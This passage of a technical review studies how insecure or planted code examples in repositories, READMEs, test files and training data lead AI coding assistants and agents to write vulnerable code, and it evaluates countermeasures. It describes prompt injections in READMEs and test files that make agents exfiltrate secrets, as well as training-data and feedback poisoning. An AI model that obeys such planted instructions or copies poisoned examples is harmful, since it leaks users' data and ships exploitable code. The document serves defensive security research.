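*ImportSnare* (2025) is the documentation attack closest to the problem of insecure examples, because it changes the code that a model writes. The attacker controls a malicious software package and some of the reference documentation that a retrieval system searches, and tries to get the model to recommend code that uses the package. In one demonstration, the researchers altered reference documentation, and GitHub Copilot then suggested a data-processing solution that depended on the malicious package. A single demonstration doesn't establish a success rate. The danger also comes from the package that the developer would install, rather than from a weakness copied from the documentation.

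Most other studies of poisoned documentation are about the actions agents take. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), for example, the attacker edits only a project's documentation and setup files, so that an agent following them installs a package from the wrong source or in a vulnerable version, possibly without writing any code.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in real README files, using a benchmark of 500. They assumed an attacker who can publish or edit documentation but has no access to the agent while it runs. When a commercial agent used the files to install software, it sent private data to the attacker in up to 85% of runs. None of the 15 people in a separate user study detected the planted instructions, though with so few participants the true detection rate could still be as high as about 18%.

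The 85% figure doesn't measure how often a model would copy a fixed password from a README. An agent that installs software is supposed to follow the README's steps, so following a planted one is a small departure from its task. A model writing a client, however, uses the README as background and has to decide which parts to imitate.

### Poisoned test files

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report one of the few results for test files. They assumed an attacker who can change any file in a repository, through a pull request or a stolen account, and who wants to steal data from whoever uses the project next. They planted malicious code in 20 real projects and ran the agent Codex, using GPT-5.4, 1,920 times across four kinds of task. They counted a run as a successful attack if a secret reached a server they controlled.

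| Task | Poisoned file | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | Test file | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | Configuration file | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | Test file | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | Test file | 8.6% |

The researchers think that agents treat test files as infrastructure and run them without inspecting them first. The agent also warned the user less often when it ran tests than when it installed a project. The rates for adding features and fixing bugs were probably lower because the agent ran the poisoned file less often.

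The planted code does its damage when it runs, and it would do the same to a person who ran the tests by hand. The danger from an insecure example, such as `verify=False` in a test helper, is different because it depends on a model repeating the example. That is most likely when the agent is writing similar code, as it might when adding a feature. The task with the highest rate in the table would give a model almost no opportunity to repeat an insecure example.

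### A search for attacks on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, looked for real attacks instead of staging them. They searched for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. They found four attacks in the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, and 43 in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments.

The number in READMEs may be low partly because a project's maintainers decide what goes into its README, while anyone with an account can write an issue. An attacker therefore needs either a change that gets through review or a maintainer who is willing to harm the README's main readers, the people who want to use the project.

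When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. So most real-world attacks may be less effective than those researchers build for experiments.

The search can't show how often attackers plant insecure examples, because those examples are fully visible. Identifying them would require evidence of the author's intentions, which a repository rarely contains.

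### Poisoned training data

Researchers studied planted code in training data before they studied it in prompts. Munir and colleagues trace this work to Schuster and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that an attacker could poison a code completion system through its training data. A later attack, TrojanPuzzle, placed material in docstrings, the written descriptions that accompany Python functions. Attackers can therefore use documentation to influence a model through its training data as well as through its context.

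To poison a model's training, attackers have to get their files into the data its developer uses. If they succeed, the model can affect people who have never opened those files. Attackers who poison the context instead don't have to wait for a new model, but they affect only requests that include the planted text.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) suggests that an attacker may not need to supply any files. It assumes the attacker is an ordinary user whose feedback on a model's answers is used in its later training. One behaviour the researchers tried to teach was using `verify=False` when fetching data from a sensitive service, the same setting as in the `parceltrack` helper. After training on the poisoned feedback, the model used it in 60% of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine check of its abilities might not reveal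 the change.

### From a planted file to product code

To put a weakness into a product through a merged file, an attacker has to succeed at several steps in a row. For requests of the kind the attacker has in mind, the expected increase in insecure output is roughly:

increase = chance of merging × chance of retrieval × rise in insecure output after retrieval

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project accepts half of the files containing planted code, 40% of matching requests retrieve that code, and retrieval raises the share of insecure output by 10 percentage points. The attacker can then expect two more insecure outputs per 100 matching requests. Once the project has merged the file, acceptance is certain, so the figure doubles to four and stays there until somebody changes the file or the way the tool retrieves it. A developer can still catch the weakness before it reaches the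 product.

None of these experiments measured how likely a project is to merge the planted material. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* asserts that projects often merge documentation changes automatically, but that claim needs figures from real projects. The contributor in XOXO already has commit rights. In the knowledge-base studies, the operator of the collection adds the code, and nobody on the developer's team sees or reviews it.

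The chance of retrieval may be higher or lower in a repository than in a large collection. A planted helper has fewer files to compete with in a small project like `parceltrack`, but some of those files may be secure clients that match the request better. If the attacker wrongly guesses what developers will ask for, the planted file will not be retrieved for most requests, as happened in Gadey's test with unplanned requests.

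The rise after retrieval was 64 points for Code Llama in Gadey's study and about 46 points in Lin's, but the planted functions in those studies could serve as nearly complete answers. A test helper that fetches one page is less similar to a production client than those functions were to the requested code. The rise for a merged helper could therefore be much closer to the 6 points in CASE-Bench, especially if the context also contains secure code. It could be higher in a project where the helper is the only example of the operation.

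These results also provide little evidence about how a model treats code it can recognise as a test. Lin and colleagues removed every function with "test" in its name before building their collection. Gadey and colleagues used a collection of the same size from the same source, so theirs probably lacks those functions too.

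## Trials of countermeasures

An insecure example, whether planted or accidental, does harm only if a tool retrieves it and the model then follows it. A team can therefore try to keep insecure code from reaching the model, weaken its influence if it does, or check the finished code for the copied weakness.

Researchers have tested written instructions, warning labels and one source of security advice with insecure code already in the context. They have also tested other retrieval methods and output checks, but not against insecure examples they had inserted. Much of the advice about tests and documentation has been recommended but not tested.

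### Instructions in the request

The simplest measure is to add a sentence to the request. Sun and colleagues tried three such sentences: an instruction to follow the repository's structure and code style, the warning "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it", and a general reminder to follow security best practices, which didn't mention existing code.

The trials in the C and C++ projects compared each agent's success in the secure and insecure copies of the same project. The ranges cover all five agents.

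| Added to the request | Gap between secure and insecure copies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Warning about existing code, or general security reminder | 11 to 32 points |

The warning and the reminder both narrowed the gap for every agent, but neither closed it. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all of its runs in the secure copies, up from 91%, so it could evidently write the code securely. In the insecure copies, where the related code was insecure, it succeeded in only 68% of its runs, up from 42%. The reminder worked better than the warning for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, while the warning worked better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

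The warning had a drawback in the backend study. Agents gained less from secure neighbours than they did when told to follow the existing style. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent copies the existing approach in a share *c* of its runs, and otherwise writes its own code, which is secure in a share *b* of cases. Then:

success with secure examples = c + (1 − c) × b

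success with insecure examples = (1 − c) × b

The difference between the two is *c*. An agent that copies less from all examples avoids some of the harm from bad ones but also loses some of the benefit of good ones. To avoid only the harm, it has to recognise which examples are insecure, and the warning doesn't identify them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol in the C and C++ projects, the calculated copying share is 49% without an instruction and 32% with the reminder. The security rate of the agent's own code rises from 82% to 100%. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that copying a secure example always produces secure code and copying an insecure one never does. They suggest that the reminder made the agent copy less and also made the code it wrote itself more secure.

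The backend results were less consistent. Compared with no instruction, the warning removed the harm from insecure neighbours for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reminder substantially improved the code that all three agents wrote without neighbours. When the researchers combined the reminder with the style instruction, insecure neighbours still did some harm, and secure ones added little or nothing.

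Asking GLM 5.3 to match the project's style doubled the harm from nearby insecure examples, from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Such a request is useful because consistent code is easier to maintain. A team might ask an agent to match names and file layout but not security settings, though Sun and colleagues did not test this narrower instruction.

### Labelling bad code or telling the model to ignore it

A warning could work better if it pointed to the bad code. Huang and colleagues tested this with their commented-out defective code in ordinary Python files. They built an editor plugin that puts a `<Vulnerable>` tag before and after commented-out code. The plugin also shows red icons to the human reader, but the model receives only the tags and not the icons.

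The tags made little difference. The share of completions with the original defect, averaged over the eleven positions, fell by 0.4 to 3 percentage points in three of the four combinations of tool and model and rose by 3 points in the fourth, Cursor with GPT-4o. This may be because a tag includes no explanation of what is wrong or what to write instead.

The researchers also tested an instruction not to refer to the commented-out code. They placed that code one line below the gap, where Copilot was especially likely to follow it. The figures are defects per 1,000 completions.

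| Tool and model | Defective comment | Comment plus instruction to ignore it | No comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 567 | 471 | 394 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 630 | 567 | 416 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 499 | 390 | 426 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 751 | 714 | 589 |

The instruction reduced defects by 4.93% to 21.84% in relative terms, which Huang and colleagues consider insufficient. These percentages understate its effect, because many of the defects would have appeared without the comment. In Copilot with GPT-4o, the instruction removed more than half of the extra defects that came with the comment, and in each tool with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it removed about a quarter.

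In Cursor with GPT-4o, the rate fell below the level without a comment. Chance could explain a difference of that size, or the instruction may have made the model more careful in general. Testing the instruction in files without the comment would help to distinguish between these explanations.

In the other three combinations, the files without the comment had fewer defects than those with the instruction. A developer who knows that an old line is bad would therefore usually do better to delete it than to tell the model to ignore it. Deleting a comment loses little, because the repository's history still contains the old version, but removing a test helper that other tests use takes more work.

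Most of these defects had nothing to do with security, and newer models might follow the instruction more reliably.

### Security rules files

A team can put its security rules in an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md`, so that nobody has to repeat them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes guidance on writing such instructions for AI code assistants. In `parceltrack`, the file could include two lines:

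```text
Product code must check certificates. verify=False is for tests only.
Read passwords from the protected store. Never copy them from examples.
```

These lines are more specific than the reminder Sun and colleagues tested, because they list the shortcuts and where each is acceptable. Experiments on instruction files give some reason to expect the lines to work. Xu and Wu found that agents usually followed the instruction file when it contradicted existing code, and Saebo and colleagues found that two of the models they tested mostly followed a rule against hardcoded passwords even when comments gave reasons for hardcoding them. But neither study tested whether agents follow a security rule when there is insecure code they could copy.

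Someone also has to think of each rule in advance. The two lines above would not address the MD5 hasher in a set of test settings. A long list of rules might cover more weaknesses, but it takes up space in every session. Rules can also become outdated. If the project renames its protected store, an agent may keep following the old instruction. The file is also worth protecting from careless or malicious edits, since agents give it so much weight.

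### Giving the model security advice

A tool can show the model how to write the code safely instead of warning it about bad code. SecCoder, an early tool of this kind, retrieved a secure example and put it in the prompt as a demonstration.

*Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes CodeGuarder, which goes further by adding an explanation. Four of the five researchers had also run the experiments on planting vulnerable functions in a code collection.

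CodeGuarder first builds a library from published vulnerabilities. For each one, a language model describes what the code was meant to do, why it was vulnerable and how the developers fixed it. The entry also includes the vulnerable and corrected code. When a request arrives, a language model splits it into smaller tasks, because one function can have several weaknesses. CodeGuarder then looks up entries for each task, gives priority to the types of weakness that models introduce most often, and adds the selected entries to the prompt.

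In one example, the retrieved code used `sprintf`, a C function that can write past the end of the memory set aside for its result, and GPT-4o used it too. When the prompt included advice about this danger, the model used `snprintf`, which limits the length of its output.

CodeGuarder's library entries contain vulnerable code, so it can add an insecure example to a prompt while trying to prevent insecure code. Unlike code marked only with a `<Vulnerable>` tag, each example comes with an explanation and a corrected version.

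CodeGuarder is one of the few measures that researchers have tested directly against insecure examples in a model's context. Lin and colleagues report that it improved security by an average of 20.12% with ordinary retrieval, and by averages of 31.53% and 21.91% in two scenarios with planted vulnerable code, with no loss of working code. Gadey and colleagues, however, found that their own planted examples still succeeded at least 40% of the time with CodeGuarder in place.

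### Finding the project's own safeguards

Source-to-sink retrieval searches the repository for details that general advice can't provide, such as which permission a particular page requires or the names of the project's safe functions. Yu and colleagues built a version that starts from the places where untrusted data enters the missing code (sources) and the sensitive operations that use the result (sinks). It traces the paths between them through up to two levels of function calls and collects the checks along the way. If it finds no path, it adds nothing to the prompt.

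They compared it with CodeGuarder, with a general security reminder, and with a placebo made of security code from an unrelated project. The table shows the share of all attempts when every prompt included the target file.

| Added to the target file | Passed functional tests | Secure | Correct but exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| Security reminder | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
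| Placebo | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| CodeGuarder | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% |
| Source-to-sink retrieval | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |

Source-to-sink retrieval raised the secure pass rate by 5.5 points, nearly half the gain from the experts' reference context. CodeGuarder raised it by 4.2 points and the reminder by 1.3. Of these three gains, only the first was statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither retrieval method was significantly better than the reminder or the placebo, so their exact advantage is uncertain.

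The reminder produced the lowest share of code that worked but was exploitable, 3.1 percentage points below the target file alone. But more than half of that drop came from code that no longer worked, in some cases because it rejected harmless input. Counting only exploitable code would therefore overstate the reminder's benefit.

The checks seem to explain most of the gain from source-to-sink retrieval. In a follow-up with three models, the gain shrank from 6.0 points to 1.2 when the researchers removed the checks and kept the rest of the path. Adding missing safeguards to the context chosen by the best ordinary method gave a similar improvement of 5.9 points.

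CodeGuarder did best on memory errors, where general advice often applies. Source-to-sink retrieval did better on access control, where 9.3% of the code was secure, compared with 3.1% for CodeGuarder and 2.0% for the target file alone. In the OpenEMR task, CodeGuarder led to one secure generation out of 18. The generated code usually checked only that the user had logged in, or required administrator rights that the legitimate clinician didn't have. Source-to-sink retrieval found the project's actual permission and led to six secure generations.

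Yu and colleagues didn't repeat their insertion test with these two security-aware methods, so the results don't show how well either would resist an added insecure exemplar. The failure labels provide only indirect evidence. Exploitable code that resembled an exemplar in the context fell from 9.0 per 100 generations with ordinary retrieval to 3.8 with the two methods, but cases where the model ignored or misused a safeguard rose from 10.7 to 21.3.

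Source-to-sink retrieval also requires tools that can analyse how data moves through the project, and it works better for some weaknesses than for others. For example, `verify=False` switches off a protection that is on by default, so there may be no check along a data path for the method to find. For the `parceltrack` client, a simpler search for the project's approved way of making requests would probably help more.

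### Checking examples before the model reads them

Yu and colleagues recommend checking retrieved code for the necessary safeguards before a model uses it as a template. They suggest static analysis, since a filter can exclude a suspicious example without proving that an attacker could exploit it. They did not test such a filter.

Data from Yu and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how well a static-analysis filter would work. When they ran their static-analysis rules on the known versions of each task's code, the rules missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the patched ones. A filter that was equally accurate on exemplars would remove about five in six of the vulnerable ones. The 4.8-point rise in exploitable code after one insertion would then shrink to about 0.8 points on average. A general filter would probably do worse, because Yu and colleagues chose rules for each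 task's type of weakness.

The filter would also remove some good examples. In the removal experiments, taking out a project's safe function lowered the secure pass rate by 8.1 points, which is more than the exploitable rate rose when one insecure example was added. A tool could reduce this loss by replacing a flagged example with a matching secure one instead of only removing it.

Munir and colleagues recommend countering hidden instructions by teaching models to treat untrusted text as data, not commands. They also discuss spotlighting, which marks text from outside sources so that a model can tell it apart from the user's request. These defences might stop a model from following an instruction in a README comment to disable certificate checks, but a model can treat the `parceltrack` helper as data and still imitate it.

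### Scanning the finished code

A check on a model's output can catch a weakness whether it came from a test helper or from training. Munir and colleagues tested several such checks on the code that ten small models wrote after reading insecure instructions in comments. They included Bandit, which is a static analyser for Python, a taint analyser, which follows untrusted input through the program, and Phi-3, a small language model used as a judge.

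| Check | Vulnerable outputs missed |
|---|---|
| Bandit | 79.3% |
| Taint analysis | 68.6% |
| Language model judge | 32.1% |
| All three together | 25.5% |

The researchers had no independently confirmed list of vulnerable outputs, so they used five detectors, including the checks in the table, to decide which outputs counted as vulnerable. When scoring each check, they compared it with the other detectors, leaving out its own verdict. Including that verdict changed the results by only about one to three points. The count omits any weakness that all the detectors missed and may include false alarms.

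On average, about 85% of the outputs were vulnerable before screening. If the judge misses 32.1% of those, roughly 27 of every 100 outputs are vulnerable and get through. With all three checks, about 22 do. The screening test didn't measure how many secure outputs each check would wrongly block, and that number determines how much extra work the check creates for developers.

The results may not apply to copied examples, because the comments were requests for specific insecure operations in web applications. A scanner can be much better at detecting a weakness that has a fixed form, such as `verify=False`.

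A team can also write a test that simulates the attack. For `parceltrack`, the test would start a server with the wrong certificate and pass only if the client refuses to connect. It would catch the copied `verify=False` and any other way of disabling the check. The team has to anticipate the weakness and maintain the test server, so this is most practical for a few important rules.

### Asking an agent to review its code

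Sun and colleagues found that agents could identify the weakness in about 70% of their own vulnerable code when asked to review it. They suggest adding a review stage to coding agents but did not measure its effect.

GPT-6 Astra wrote vulnerable code in 33 of 60 runs in the insecure copies, and it identified the weakness in 25 of those when it reviewed the code. If the agent had repaired all 25 correctly, the share of vulnerable runs would have fallen from 55% to 13%, the largest reduction that acting on the reviews could have achieved in these runs.

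The actual improvement could be much smaller, because the researchers asked the agent only whether the code contained bugs and didn't ask it to fix them. An agent might identify a missing check but then put it in the wrong place, as models sometimes did in the OpenEMR task, or break the program while adding it.

The agents also reviewed only vulnerable code, so the results don't show how often an agent would report a bug in secure code and make an unnecessary change. To measure a review stage properly, researchers would need to apply it to every output, let the agent make its changes, and run the functional tests and exploits again.

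A separate agent could review the code without reading the first agent's session. It might be less likely to defend earlier choices, but it could still find the same insecure example in the repository and conclude that the new code follows the project's conventions. A review adds time and computation to every session, even when the original code was fine.

### Fixing the examples

Repairing the existing code addresses the cause, and Sun and colleagues recommend doing it before giving an agent new work. Their paired experiments are indirect evidence for this, since the agents wrote more secure code in the repaired copies.

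The backend results also suggest that replacing an insecure example is better than deleting it. On average, deleting the insecure neighbours would reverse the 3.4-point drop they cause, while replacing them with secure ones would gain 7.8 points. These figures are for complete product applications, so the benefit of repairing a single test helper could be much smaller.

The `parceltrack` helper could trust a certificate made for the tests:

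```python
# tests/helpers.py
def get_json(path):
    return requests.get(BASE_URL + path,
                        verify="tests/ca.pem").json()
```

When a test sets `verify` to the path of a test certificate file, Requests accepts only servers whose certificates trace back to that file. If a model copies the line into the product, the client will normally reject the production server and fail at once. A developer is much more likely to notice this failure than a client that connects without checking certificates. However, the team has to create the test certificate and renew it before it expires, and a developer in a hurry may still suppress the error with `verify=False`.

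The README needs a different repair. Replacing `parcel123` with `YOUR-PASSWORD` removes the password but still shows readers and models a password typed into the code. An environment variable, a value that the system supplies when the program runs, avoids this:

```python
client = connect("https://localhost:8443", user="admin",
                 password=os.environ["PARCELTRACK_PASSWORD"])
```

Copying this line into the product no longer puts a password in the code, but newcomers have to set the variable before the example works.

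Some shortcuts, such as the fast MD5 hasher, have no convenient secure replacement. A project could keep MD5 in its test settings and add a startup check that stops the live site from starting if a model copies MD5 into the live settings.

### Finding examples and keeping them out of the context

Some scanners skip tests by default, so a team may need to scan its test folder separately to find insecure examples. To keep the alerts manageable, the team could start with examples that resemble product code or that several people are likely to reuse. The `parceltrack` helper would qualify, but a deliberately broken certificate in an error-handling test might not.

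Documentation needs its own check because a scanner that reads Python files may not examine Python examples inside a README, and a credential scanner may skip `parcel123` as a dummy value. One solution is to keep the examples in separate files that the team can run and scan, and to build the documentation from those files.

Excluding the whole test folder from the model's context takes less work, but it also removes useful information. Tests show how to call an interface, what it returns and how it should handle errors. Without them, a model may guess these details wrongly or write code that fails the excluded tests. The exclusion may also be incomplete. Cursor users reported that ignored files still seemed to reach the model. The team would also have to exclude the README separately.

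The table applies the main measures to `parceltrack`. The entries are predictions based on how each measure works, not results of a trial.

| Measure | Copied `verify=False` | Copied `parcel123` | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security reminder | Less likely | Less likely | May produce less working code |
| Rules file naming both shortcuts | Less likely | Less likely | Someone must keep it current |
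| Static analysis of product code | Caught | Caught only if a rule covers simple passwords | False alarms |
| Test with a wrong certificate | Caught | Missed | Writing and maintaining the test |
| Test certificate in the helper | Source removed | No effect | Creating and renewing the certificate |
| Environment variable in the README | No effect | Source removed | One more step for newcomers |
| Excluding `tests/` from the index | Less likely, but other routes remain | No effect | Loses examples of how the interface works |

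Cleaning up the repository doesn't remove what the model learned in training. A model could still write `verify=False` in a project that has never contained it, and only the checks on the finished client would catch it.
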